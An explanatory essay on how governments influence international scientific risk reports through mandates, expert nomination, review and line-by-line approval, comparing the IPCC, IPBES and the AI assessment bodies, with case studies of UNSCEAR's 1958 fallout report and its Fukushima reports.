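# How government nomination of experts shapes international risk reports

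## Who chooses the experts, and where governments can change a report

In an international scientific assessment, a group of experts reviews the existing research on a danger so that governments can debate what to do from a shared account of the facts. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) has written such reports since the 1950s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, does the same for the climate, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does it for nature. Two newer efforts cover artificial intelligence: the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned around a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the General Assembly created in August 2025.

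Governments nominate many of the people who write these reports or advise on them. This raises the question of whether experts chosen by governments can write what those governments do not want to read. Choosing experts is only one way a government can influence a report, and probably not the strongest, so it helps to follow an assessment from its commission to its publication.

### From mandate to final text

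Before an assessment starts, governments write its mandate, the formal decision about what the body may study. Topics they exclude stay out no matter who the experts are. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) confined the AI panel to "the non-military domain". The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), therefore leaves out military AI and autonomous weapons. It also leaves out malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain, but discusses such use by non-state actors. UNSCEAR's scope is also limited, and according to UNIS Vienna, the UN's information service in Vienna, the committee does not assess nuclear safety or emergency planning.

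At the IPCC, a scoping meeting drafts the report's outline. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), member governments then decide whether to have a report at all and agree on its scope. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on her observation of IPCC plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, describes how governments go through the proposed chapter titles and bullet points term by term. Some have opposed references to "fossil fuel" because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change. Authors keep a good deal of freedom under an approved outline, but if a topic has no heading, someone has to argue for including it. For the AI Safety Report, by contrast, the chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, decides the scope under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

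Each country in the IPCC nominates experts through a focal point, a national office that alerts the country's scientists and submits their names. Observer organisations can also nominate, as can the IPCC's bureaux, the groups of scientists whom governments elect to run it. IPBES gives governments more control. Other "relevant stakeholders", mostly scientific institutions, may nominate experts, but IPBES procedures limit their candidates to at most a fifth of the places. Anyone could apply to the UN's AI panel, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General had only to give "due consideration" to the names that states put forward.

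Those who nominate experts usually do not select them. An IPCC working group's bureau chooses the authors and may go outside the lists to people it knows through their publications. At IPBES, a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel chooses. IPBES (2025) describes its members reviewing hundreds of applications, guiding the scoping of assessments and reviewing drafts several times. Governments still have influence under both arrangements, because the selectors owe their posts to them. Hughes, in *Governments*, recounts how the IPCC's sitting chair, Robert Watson, lost his post in the 2002 election. The United States had opposed him over his advocacy of climate action, and many members also thought it was a developing country's turn to hold the chair.

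Governments have no formal role in drafting at the IPCC or IPBES, but they comment on drafts at the review stage. At the IPCC, experts comment first, the authors revise, and then experts and governments comment on the new draft. Each government sends a single integrated set of comments through its focal point. The authors must take account of the comments but need not accept them, and after publication the IPCC posts the drafts, comments and replies online. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated a panel of advisers for the AI Safety Report, and the panel gave "technical feedback only". The writers used that feedback where they thought it appropriate, along with comments from senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

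The bodies differ most in how they approve reports. At the IPCC and IPBES, delegates of the member governments go line by line through the summary for policymakers, the short version that most politicians and journalists read. De Pryck describes how this works at the IPCC. The chair opens a sentence for discussion, delegates ask for changes, and the authors answer from a podium. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet with the authors at the back of the room. If many do, the chair sends them to a contact group, which can meet for days under two leaders, a delegate from a developed country and another from a developing one. The sentence then returns to the full session, where the delegates agree to it, record a disagreement or delete it.

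Authors also have some power here, since changing the text without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. De Pryck cites the philosopher John Broome, himself an author, on a paragraph about climate justice that governments nearly deleted. After the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative".

Governments "accept" the long chapters as a whole, rather than negotiating them as they do the summary. But the IPCC's rules allow changes to an accepted chapter where these are needed to make it consistent with the summary, so a week's negotiation over the summary can also change the underlying scientific text.

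Neither AI body has an approval stage. The UN panel's secretariat says the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and Bengio and colleagues say their writers have full discretion.

| Body | Who nominates | Who selects | Who reviews drafts | Who has the last word on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | Member states appoint their own experts | Nobody else | Official descriptions mention no separate stage | The committee, which issues the reports |
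| IPCC | Governments, observer organisations, bureaux | The working group's bureau, which may add people from outside the lists | Experts; then governments and experts | Summary: governments, line by line, in consultation with authors. Chapters: authors, subject to acceptance by governments |
| IPBES | Governments; stakeholders' candidates may fill up to 20% of places | Multidisciplinary Expert Panel | Experts; then governments and experts | Summary: governments, line by line, by consensus. Chapters: governments accept them as a whole |
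| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international organisations nominate advisers, not writers | The chair appoints writers; advisers serve on nomination alone | Outside specialists; then advisers, senior researchers, industry and civil society | The chair and the writing team |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Open call, with states free to nominate | The Secretary-General recommends; the General Assembly appointed the members by vote in February 2026 | The panel's own members; the founding resolution provides for no government review | The panel |

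UNSCEAR differs from the other bodies in that states' appointees write its reports, so a later round of government approval would add little. Japan's Ministry of the Environment, in *United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR)* (2024), describes a committee of experts appointed by 31 member countries. These experts are designated representatives, meaning that a state names them and nobody else has a say. The committee's own 1988 report lists its members as "national delegations". The AI Safety Report also has designated representatives, but they do not write any of it.

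### What a change to the text can look like

A hypothetical report might say, "The owners have neglected the dam above the town, and it will probably burst within ten years." A government that dislikes this sentence has at least four ways to make it more acceptable.

A draft report might say, "The owners have neglected the dam above the town, and it will probably burst within ten years." A government can change the framing, meaning the kind of problem the danger appears to be and whose problem it is. "The town needs better flood defences, because the dam above it will probably burst within ten years" keeps the forecast but no longer mentions the owners. The government can ask for hedging, which is wording that lowers the stated certainty or strength of a finding, such as "The owners have neglected the dam above the town, and it might burst within ten years." It can press for omission, which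 means leaving out something the evidence would support including. "The owners have neglected the dam above the town" is true but leaves out the danger. Or all the participants can settle on consensus wording, which is text they can all accept but which may fall short of what most of them believe, such as "Maintenance is one of several factors that affect the safety of dams."

None of these edits is improper in itself. If the engineers' evidence supports only "might", changing the wording to "might" is a correction. Readers can't tell whether a change is a distortion unless they know what the evidence supported before anyone objected.

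The IPCC has a partial safeguard against arbitrary hedging. Its authors must use calibrated language, fixed terms that reflect the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature. The IPCC's guidance note for authors, in use since 2010, provides two scales. Confidence runs through five levels, from very low to very high, and combines the quality of the evidence with how far it agrees; it is a judgement and does not stand for a percentage. Likelihood does stand for a percentage:

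| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The scale lets anyone who compares drafts see a downgrade, such as a change from "very likely" to "likely". But the ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "very likely" and "likely". A delegate can therefore ask for the weaker term without asking the authors to write anything untrue.

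A second rule limits what the experts may conclude. IPBES summaries must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive"; the IPCC's term is "policy-neutral", and the General Assembly gave the AI panel nearly the same instruction. Roughly, experts may describe the consequences of a choice but may not tell governments which choice to make. They could write "Without repairs, the dam will probably burst within ten years", but not "The owners should repair the dam". However, a clear enough statement of consequences can feel like an instruction to those whose conduct it describes. De Pryck lists prescriptiveness among the standard objections in approval sessions, along with clarity, accuracy and balance, and a delegate can raise it sincerely or as a pretext.

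### Why involve governments at all

The people who built the IPCC thought the benefits of government interference outweighed its harms. Hughes quotes its first chair, Bert Bolin, who argued that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments that their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part in. A later chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told a UN summit in 2009 that because all governments had approved the latest report, they had "full ownership of its contents". Participants generally expect that a government will not dispute an approved statement when it negotiates a treaty.

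Governments also know things that authors don't. According to De Pryck, most government comments make a summary clearer, and some supply a "reality check" on abstract claims. The IPCC goes further in its fact sheet on approval, crediting the line-by-line process with making statements "as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible". But De Pryck also reports a conflicting complaint from other researchers, that governments insert vague terms and caveats until a sentence becomes generic. The process probably makes some sentences clearer and others vaguer.

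Bolin's argument that people trust a report more when their own scientists are among its authors supports wide nomination, while Pachauri's argument about ownership supports having governments approve every line. The evidence that approval creates ownership is mixed. After the IPCC approved the summary of its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States stated in the meeting record that approval did not mean endorsement of all the findings. At the next UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report. Civil society groups, however, have used approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, where a government's earlier consent carries some weight.

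The AI Safety Report is meant to gain governments' trust without giving them a veto. Its nominated advisers cannot block any of the text, but according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel, they will "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI, warns that complete isolation from governments can make findings irrelevant to the people who have to act on them.

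### Which stage changed the sentence?

A change from "very likely" in a draft to "likely" in the published summary could have several causes. The first draft may have been wrong. Delegates may have demanded the change in the approval session, or a government may have asked for it months earlier in a written comment. The author may have favoured the milder word all along, and a ministry may have nominated her for that reason. Or she may share the assumptions of the country where she works, and would have done so whoever nominated her.

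These causes usually occur together. *Politics of approval*, a study of the IPCC, treats the election of the bureau, the outline, the nomination of authors and the government review as successive ways to influence the same text, and a government with the staff to use one of them tends to use the rest. Hughes counted interventions at an IPCC plenary in South Korea in 2010. Ten countries made 64% of them and took up 69% of the speaking time, in an organisation with well over a hundred members. Most of the ten were rich countries with large scientific communities, and such countries also supply many authors. So a finding that reports favour the views of countries with many nominees would not show that the nominees were the cause.

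Comparing the last draft of a summary with the approved version separates the effect of the approval session from the effect of author selection, because the authors are the same for both. But the comparison misses changes made before the session. De Pryck notes that authors read the government comments for "red lines" and sometimes censor themselves before the session opens, so a sentence the session leaves unchanged may have been weakened weeks earlier. Because the IPCC publishes the review comments and the authors' replies, one could also check whether authors give way more readily to their own government than to others.

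The effect of nomination is the hardest to isolate, because it leaves no marked-up draft and nobody can read the chapter that a different author would have written. The cleanest comparison would be between government nominees and experts chosen another way for the same chapter. An IPCC bureau finds some authors itself, and IPBES leaves a fifth of places open to other institutions' candidates. But these experts write jointly with the nominees, and the chapter appears under all their names, so the two groups' contributions are hard to separate.

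## Radiation and nuclear tests: the first UNSCEAR reports, 1955 to 1962

UNSCEAR's first reports show the effect of government nomination alone, because governments did not approve the reports afterwards. Three of the states that designated the scientists were also causing the radiation danger under study, by testing nuclear weapons in the open air.

### Why governments set up the committee

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said the fallout was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way". *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) describes how such reassurances led scientists, including some who had worked closely with the Commission, to challenge it. The Commission attributed their dissent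 to "emotionalism". In April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a standstill agreement on tests.

The dispute reached the UN General Assembly in 1955. The agenda item, listed in the United Nations' *Effects of atomic radiation*, covered coordinating information on radiation and health and spreading information about the effects of hydrogen-bomb tests. On 3 December the Assembly created UNSCEAR and asked it to collate what was known about the effects of radiation on people and their environment, according to the United Nations' *Effects of Atomic Radiation* (1958). The fifteen members were Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, India, Japan, Mexico, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States.

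Having governments send the scientists made practical sense because governments held most of the measurements. Without the nuclear powers, UNSCEAR would have had much less to assess. In the minutes of a later debate, the United Nations' *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958), an American delegate says that the United States had proposed UNSCEAR, helped to set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries, analysed some 25,000 samples and supplied about a fifth of the reports and papers that UNSCEAR received.

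Historians have suggested less public-spirited reasons. Herran (2013), in *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, traces the monitoring networks to military surveillance in the late 1940s and describes the "diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques" that governments used to control the committee's debate and its public image. Soraya Boudia has argued that political leaders used expert bodies to restore public trust, and that UNSCEAR helped them delay the more radical remedy activists wanted, a test ban. While a committee is studying a question, a government can say that the facts are not yet known. Lindee and colleagues describe something similar in the United States, where officials cited some findings as proof that more data were needed, however strong the existing data were.

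In its 1958 report, the committee called for more research, as one would expect if delay was the purpose. One would also expect it to play down the risk from low doses and avoid the subject of a ban, but it did neither.

### The wording on low doses

The scientific question in the dispute was whether radiation is harmless below some threshold dose. Fallout gave most people a very small dose. If a threshold existed, and the total dose from fallout and other sources stayed under it, the tests might be harming almost nobody outside the test areas. But if harm was proportional to dose even at very low doses, a tiny risk to each person would still mean many victims across the world's population.

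The 228-page report came out on 10 August 1958. A newspaper story from that week, *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* (Papers Past), reproduces its main conclusions. The committee wrote that even tiny doses were "liable to cause deleterious genetic, and perhaps also somatic, effects." Genetic effects appear in descendants, and somatic effects appear in the exposed person's own body. Strauss had been much more reassuring. The committee added that a slow rise in radioactivity might do appreciable damage to large populations before anyone could identify radiation as the cause.

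The report also said that its estimates might be too low, so mankind should "proceed with great caution", but that they might instead exaggerate the danger of long exposure to low levels of radiation. It said only intensive research could settle the question. This looks like a compromise written to satisfy rival members.

But scientists who did not need Soviet colleagues to agree to their text wrote much the same. AALCO, an intergovernmental legal organisation of Asian and African states, reprinted extracts from a study by Britain's Medical Research Council. The British scientists wrote that "any additional exposure, however small, must be expected to raise the mutation rate", which is a little firmer than "liable to". They thought there was too little evidence to conclude reliably whether long exposure to small doses causes leukaemia. Like UNSCEAR, they were confident about genetic harm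 but unsure about somatic harm.

Most of the committee's hedging on low doses was probably honest uncertainty, since new evidence was still mixed. In the United Nations debate that December, the physicist Rolf Sievert, speaking for Sweden, reported recent work that cast doubt on whether mutations stay proportional to dose at very small doses. If that held up, and if leukaemia also came from mutations, the long-lived fallout might matter very little. But Sievert also reported that radioactivity in the upper air over Sweden had reached five times the previous record.

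### The votes on nuclear tests

The argument over tests was much more openly political. The Soviet Union had stopped its own tests on 31 March 1958 and appealed to the other two nuclear powers to follow, as an Albanian delegate reminded the United Nations that autumn. In the scientific committee, the Soviet side proposed a call for the "immediate cessation of test explosions of nuclear weapons". UNSCEAR would in effect have been endorsing Soviet foreign policy. India proposed a different addition, a statement that nuclear tests were the main current source of the rise in worldwide contamination. Both proposals failed, and footnotes in the report recorded how each country voted:

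| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet: call for an immediate end to tests | Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic (Egypt and Syria) | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, United States | Belgium, India |
| Indian: name tests as the main source of rising contamination | Brazil, France, India, Japan, United States | Argentina, Australia, Britain, Mexico, Sweden | Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic |

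The majority adopted a paragraph that was milder than the Soviet one but still fairly direct. The committee wrote that all steps to reduce the irradiation of human populations "will act to the benefit of human health", and that these steps include avoiding unnecessary medical and industrial exposure and "the cessation of contamination of the environment by explosions of nuclear weapons". It acknowledged that controlling these sources involved national and international decisions outside the scope of its work.

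The sentence drops the Soviet draft's demand and the word "immediate". It states consequences instead, in a form that the IPCC and IPBES would later call policy-relevant. It also addresses contamination rather than explosions, so a government that tested underground and leaked nothing would have had no reason to object to it.

The framing also helped the nuclear powers, because comparing weapons tests with X-rays can make the tests look minor. The British study had estimated that fallout gave the reproductive organs a dose of about 1% of natural background radiation, and diagnostic X-rays 22%. But the committee also pointed out that fallout reaches the whole world population, while only some people receive medical or occupational exposure, and that the hazards from fallout are "beyond the control of the exposed persons".

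Sievert told the Assembly that the members were unanimous on the science and that their disagreement over this paragraph was mainly about how to read the committee's terms of reference. India's abstention on the Soviet text gives his account some support. India's government was campaigning for an immediate end to tests, so its scientist would have voted yes if he had simply followed national policy. The Soviet and Czechoslovak votes were predictable from their governments' positions.

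The vote on India's proposal is harder to explain in Sievert's way. Whether weapons tests were the main source of rising contamination is a question of fact, but the committee split five to five, with five abstentions. Without a majority, the statement was left out of the report. The split did not follow Cold War lines. The United States voted to name tests as the main source, Britain and neutral Sweden voted against, and the Soviet Union abstained. Some members may have objected to the phrasing, or may have thought the statement was true but outside their mandate.

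After these votes, the members adopted the whole report unanimously. Readers usually cannot tell from consensus wording who wanted something stronger, but here they could find this in the footnotes.

### The calculation published separately

The committee's estimates of harm covered the most heavily exposed generation. That understates the effect of fallout, because a single explosion exposes people for decades. Radioactive strontium and caesium stay in the stratosphere for years before falling, then persist in soil and food. The UN secretariat, with a group of the committee's own experts, therefore wrote a working paper, *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), which set out to calculate the total harm over all future time.

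For genetic harm, under the assumption that there is no threshold, the method comes down to a multiplication:

people affected = K × population × total average dose to the reproductive organs

K is the number of people affected per unit of dose. To estimate it, the experts needed the share of births already affected by spontaneous mutation, which they put at 1 to 4%, and the dose that would double that share, which they put at 10 to 100 rem (a unit of radiation dose). They also multiplied by 3/7, a factor from a model population in which everyone has children at 30 and dies at 70. At the optimistic end, K is 3/7 × 0.01 ÷ 100, or about 43 people per million for each rem. At the pessimistic end, it is about 1,710. The genetic assumptions alone therefore leave a fortyfold range, before accounting for uncertainty about the amount of fallout or how well houses would shield people from it.

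The paper also compared stopping tests with continuing them. Under its equations, strontium-90 on the ground where people live would level off at about 27 times the amount at the end of 1958 if testing continued at the average rate of 1954 to 1958. If there is no threshold dose below which radiation is harmless, each further year of testing at a given rate adds the same number of eventual injuries, a result that opponents of testing could use to strong effect.

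The committee did not include this paper in its report. It explained that the paper had been finished just before the final session, held from 9 to 13 June 1958, and that members had not had time to study and accept it. This is believable, because the Assembly had asked for the report at the earliest possible date and the committee sent it off on the last day of the session. The committee also had the paper distributed alongside the report, which suggests it was not trying to suppress the work. Still, the all-time totals were circulated without the committee's endorsement, and a government that disliked them could point that out.

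The report did contain alarming numbers. India's delegate praised its last chapter for giving the first quantitative estimates of radiation hazards in an international document. The Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, concluded from its findings that continued testing could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within one generation. The report had a more basic gap in its measurements. India complained that the main data came from a few countries and were "grossly inadequate" for working out world averages.

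### Did the committee delay a test ban?

Some governments certainly made use of the uncertainty. In the December debate, the American and South African delegates repeated the committee's warning that its estimates were tentative, with wide margins of error. The American delegate then recommended the report as a guide for doctors, scientists and engineers, but did not mention the passage on ending tests. Zorin said the committee had found it "imperative" to halt contamination by tests, which is stronger than what the committee wrote.

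But the committee doesn't seem to have delayed anything. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958, less than three months after the report appeared, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970). The next day the United States Mission to the United Nations (1958) cabled Washington that delegates had removed a call for immediate cessation from an Indian-backed resolution, by 36 votes to 26 with 19 abstentions. These diplomats were free to demand an immediate end to tests, and most of those who voted chose not to. By 1961 the Soviet Union itself was telling the United Nations that the question of tests could not be solved apart from general disarmament. A bolder paragraph from fifteen scientists would probably not have changed much of this.

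The UN Information Service makes the opposite claim in its anniversary press release *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006), which credits UNSCEAR's first two reports with laying the scientific grounds for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The second, *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (1962), came out in August of that year. The press release gives no evidence that the negotiators relied on either report. The release also quotes Yasuhito Sasaki, the committee's chairman at the time, who recalled that governments in the early days were "very hesitant to talk about radiation" and that UNSCEAR was one place where they exchanged information.

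The historians may well be right about motives. But governments that set up a committee to gain time can still receive a report they did not want, and something like that seems to have happened in 1958.

### An American study without government nominees

The US National Academy of Sciences, a private body, published its own study of the biological effects of atomic radiation (BEAR) in 1956. No government nominated the study's members, and it had a reputation as the detached judgement of eminent scientists. If government nomination had made UNSCEAR cautious, BEAR should have been noticeably less so.

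The Academy's study was less independent than its reputation suggested. The Academy's scientists negotiated it with the Atomic Energy Commission and Britain's Medical Research Council. Their consensus was fragile, and some participants later became disaffected. The study's dose figures were also almost the same as UNSCEAR's, and the American delegate told the Assembly that the two sets "corresponded very closely".

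BEAR did go further than UNSCEAR in one respect. According to a US government paper republished by the EPA (2015), it recommended a maximum dose to the reproductive organs up to age 30, for radiation workers and for the population as a whole. The same paper describes the 1958 UNSCEAR report as a summary of current knowledge with predictions of exposure. UNSCEAR's mandate explains this difference at least as well as nomination does, because the Assembly had asked it to collate information, while other bodies set limits.

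So nomination can't fully explain cautious, negotiated text. An agency that controls the programme under study, and can classify the data, has influence over scientists it did not pick. But the comparison doesn't show that nomination has no effect, because governments were involved in both studies. Nomination changed which governments were involved. The BEAR scientists had to deal with American and British institutions, while UNSCEAR had Soviet, Indian and Egyptian members who could put their own sentences to a vote. Zorin recalled that the representative of the United Arab Republic had also used a committee session to warn that French tests in the Sahara would expose Africa to contamination, a warning unlikely to have been raised on an American panel.

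### What the rivals could agree on

At the height of the arms race, scientists designated by both sides agreed that fallout was raising radiation levels worldwide and that even the smallest dose could cause genetic harm. They also agreed on the rough size of the doses from different sources. They could not agree to call for an end to tests, or even to name tests as the main source of the rise in radiation. Their governments kept arguing about who was to blame, and Zorin accused the United States of timing its Pacific tests for the seasons when the winds blew towards Asia.

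The governments voted unanimously on 8 December 1958 to keep the committee going. The Secretary-General had suggested widening its work, and the ideas included an international monitoring service. The Soviet Union said this would divert the committee from its important tasks, and France and South Africa also opposed giving it new functions. In the resolution, the governments left out the monitoring service and asked everyone concerned to send the committee their data.

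## UNSCEAR on Chernobyl and Fukushima

UNSCEAR has grown from 15 member states to 31. Each still appoints a representative, who usually brings advisers. About 180 scientists from 30 member states attended the May 2024 session in Vienna, according to UNIS Vienna. That is too many people to write a report together, so smaller expert groups draft the reports between sessions. UNSCEAR counted 57 experts from 20 member states, including four critical reviewers, in the group behind its 2024 evaluation of public exposure to radiation. The delegations discuss each draft in session, ask for changes and approve it for publication. Governments' nominees can therefore influence a text both as drafters and as the delegates who approve it.

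In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's east coast, and three reactor cores melted. Eighteen countries offered most of the more than 80 experts for UNSCEAR's first full report on the accident, *Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation* (2014), and the committee added a few whom no country had offered. Every expert group had a Japanese adviser, and Japan's representative, Yoshiharu Yonekura, was both his government's scientific contact for the project and the committee's rapporteur. Japan's delegation had 15 members over the sessions of 2011 to 2013, more than any other country's. Some of this involvement was unavoidable because Japanese agencies held many of the measurements, as the nuclear powers had in the 1950s.

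The committee estimated that adults from the evacuated districts had received less than 10 millisieverts (mSv) on average in the first year. People in Japan receive about 2.1 mSv a year from natural sources. The committee expected no "discernible" rise in radiation-related illness among the public, but left open whether thyroid cancer would increase among the most exposed children.

From the start, it was outside the committee's remit to draw lessons or discuss policy on human rights, public health protection, accident management or nuclear safety, or to advise Japan's government. Its timeline shows that official guidance on taking iodine tablets, which protect the thyroid gland, came on 16 March, after the evacuation around the plant had finished. The committee did not ask who was responsible for the delay. It called mental and social harm the most important health effect of the disaster,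 but estimating that harm was also outside its remit.

### The Belgian protest

The delegations met in May 2013 to discuss the draft. Back in Brussels, the head of the Belgian delegation, Hans Vanmarcke, gave a critical account of the meeting to Belgium's radiation protection association. Marc Molitor reported the dispute for the Belgian broadcaster RTBF under the headline "Les délégués belges indignés". Alex Rosen, a German doctor who later helped write a critique of the UNSCEAR report, translated the article into English as *Shocked UNSCEAR members in Belgium protest*. The Belgians told Molitor that everything in the draft seemed written to minimise the consequences of the disaster. They threatened not to sign, and some considered walking out. They then received an offer to include their objections, and those of other experts, mainly British, in a revised draft.

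Delegations sent in two more rounds of comments before the committee endorsed the final text. Some of what it published answers the Belgian objections at least in part:

| Belgian objection | Published text |
|---|---|
| Average doses hide the high ones | Still mostly district averages, but with a warning that some people received two or three times the average |
| The draft rules out any risk to the fetus | A few women may have received doses that doubled their unborn children's risk of leukaemia, though too few for a discernible increase |
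| Some delegations want to suggest that doses below 100 mSv are harmless | Risk models imply some extra cancer risk even at 10 mSv |
| Japan's government and TEPCO, the plant's owner, withheld details | The committee relied on TEPCO's figures for workers, but made its own estimates for 12 of the 13 with the highest internal doses |

The passage on pregnancy is hard to reconcile with the draft that Molitor describes. Either the committee changed the text or his description was too harsh. The committee's 2013 summary for the General Assembly does not mention pregnant women in its Fukushima findings. That would be consistent with a late addition to the full report, but summaries leave a lot out. The published volume contains neither the May draft nor the delegations' comments, so readers cannot trace any change. The committee's footnotes in 1958 showed which countries wanted stronger wording,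 but its 2013 report to the General Assembly records no vote or dissent.

Belgium does not seem to have lost standing because of the protest. By November 2018 its representative was chairing the committee, according to the United Nations. In 2024 the members elected another Belgian as chair, Sarah Baatout, who had been a member of the 2011–2013 delegation.

### Nominees of nuclear governments

Keith Baverstock, a former radiation adviser at the World Health Organization's European office, argued at a press conference in Tokyo that UNSCEAR was not independent, because governments with economically important nuclear power programmes had "overwhelmingly" nominated its members. He said the same governments also funded it (*Expert slams UN report on Fukushima nuclear disaster*, BCCJ Acumen, 2015). The German newsletter Strahlentelex (2014) summarises an article in which he called for a new report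 by a wider range of experts, including critics of nuclear power.

He was right that most members had nuclear power stations: 20 of the 27 member states did at the time. But the split Molitor describes does not closely match which countries had them. Molitor names experts from Russia, Belarus, the United States, Poland and Argentina as the main source of attempts to play down the harm, and says the Japanese had come to share their view. Poland and Belarus had no nuclear power stations then, though both planned to build them. The Belgians got support from British and Australian members, and Belgium and Britain both had reactors. Molitor found it tempting to explain the dispute by the geopolitics of nuclear power, but added that experts within a country can disagree.

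A scientist's career may matter more than the government that appoints her. Molitor reported that many of the experts who played down the harm also worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear power, or for the body that recommends radiation dose limits. He also wrote that a Belgian expert had complained by letter about another delegate's conflict of interest at an earlier session, and that the committee had refused to record the complaint in the minutes.

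UNSCEAR required everyone who worked on the Fukushima report to declare possible conflicts of interest, although Baverstock told The Asahi Shimbun that members did not have to disclose past work in the nuclear industry. The secretariat and the committee's officers reviewed the declarations and found no conflicts. Because nuclear agencies employ so many of the field's specialists, this finding suggests that the reviewers had a fairly narrow idea of what counts as a conflict.

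### What "no discernible increase" means

The main dispute was over one phrase. In Japan, a person's lifetime chance of getting a solid cancer (any cancer except those of the blood) is about 35%. UNSCEAR estimated that a dose of 100 mSv would add about 1.3 percentage points to that. If risk is proportional to dose, 10 mSv would add about 0.13 points.

In a town of 100,000 people who each received 10 mSv, about 35,000 would get cancer anyway and the radiation would cause another 130 cases, but the number of cancers in a town of that size typically varies by about 150 through chance alone. Comparing the town's cancer count with that of an identical town that had received no fallout would not reliably show which one had been exposed. "No discernible increase" means that health statistics would not reveal the extra cases, and the committee wrote that the phrase "does not equate to absence of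 risk".

Applying the same fraction to Fukushima Prefecture's roughly two million residents gives about 2,600 extra cancers on top of 700,000. Chance variation in a population that large is only about 700 cases, too small to hide the increase. The extra cases would still be hard to find because nobody knows exactly what share of residents would have developed cancer without the accident. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in that share is enough to hide most of them, and changes in smoking, diet or screening could easily produce one. BCCJ Acumen gives a similar range of 2,500 to 3,800 extra cases among the Japanese public, which Baverstock said were "to be expected" even if nobody could ever identify them.

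Baverstock's best-known example was the nearly 10,000 plant workers who had received more than 10 mSv in about 18 months. He calculated that this would cause about 50 extra cancers. UNSCEAR's risk estimate, applied to all 25,000 workers at their average dose of 10 to 12 mSv, gives 30 to 40, so his figure is a little high but reasonable. About 4,000 of those 10,000 workers would get cancer anyway, and that number could vary by chance by about 50 in either direction, so Baverstock and UNSCEAR can both be right.

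The committee did estimate extra cases for the 173 workers with doses of 100 mSv or more, expecting two or three in addition to about 70 that would occur without radiation. For the other 24,700 workers, it wrote that the risks would be low and any increase not discernible. Applying the committee's own method to this larger group gives about 30 extra cases, roughly ten times as many as among the 173. The International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a campaigning group whose German section Rosen belonged to, made a related complaint. In ten objections from 19 of its national affiliates, IPPNW (2014) criticised UNSCEAR for not presenting the conclusions that follow from the total dose to the population.

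UNSCEAR left such totals out because multiplying a tiny, uncertain risk by millions of people produces a number that looks far more reliable than it is. In 2012, according to United Nations minutes, it advised against calculating numbers of cases from low doses, citing the estimates others had made after Fukushima as an example.

The phrase "no discernible increase" also suited a divided committee, because delegates who believe that doses below 100 mSv are harmless can accept it, and so can those who believe that every dose adds some risk. It is unclear whether the members chose it for that reason.

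The UN General Assembly's *Compte rendu analytique de la 14e séance* (2013) reports that the committee's chair, Carl-Magnus Larsson, told governments that models implied a slightly higher cancer risk, but that no perceptible rise in cases should be expected. The press release's headline, "Increase in cancer unlikely following Fukushima exposure, says UN report", did not mention the slightly higher risk.

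### A second report without Japanese lead authors

Better data have since contradicted one of the main criticisms, that UNSCEAR underestimated the doses. Baverstock had objected that the committee chose the lowest of several estimates of the radioactive material released. UNSCEAR conceded that this figure might be too low. But outside the evacuated areas it had calculated doses mainly from radioactive material measured on the ground and in food, so the total release mattered much less there. The few direct measurements of radioactivity in people's bodies indicated doses lower than the committee's estimates, by a factor of three to five for the thyroid and up to ten for the whole body.

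UNSCEAR reviewed the evidence again in *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident*, which it released in 2021 and finalised in 2022. The revised dose estimates were lower than the earlier ones or about the same, according to the UN Information Service (2021). The committee also became firmer about thyroid cancer and no longer expected a discernible increase in any age group.

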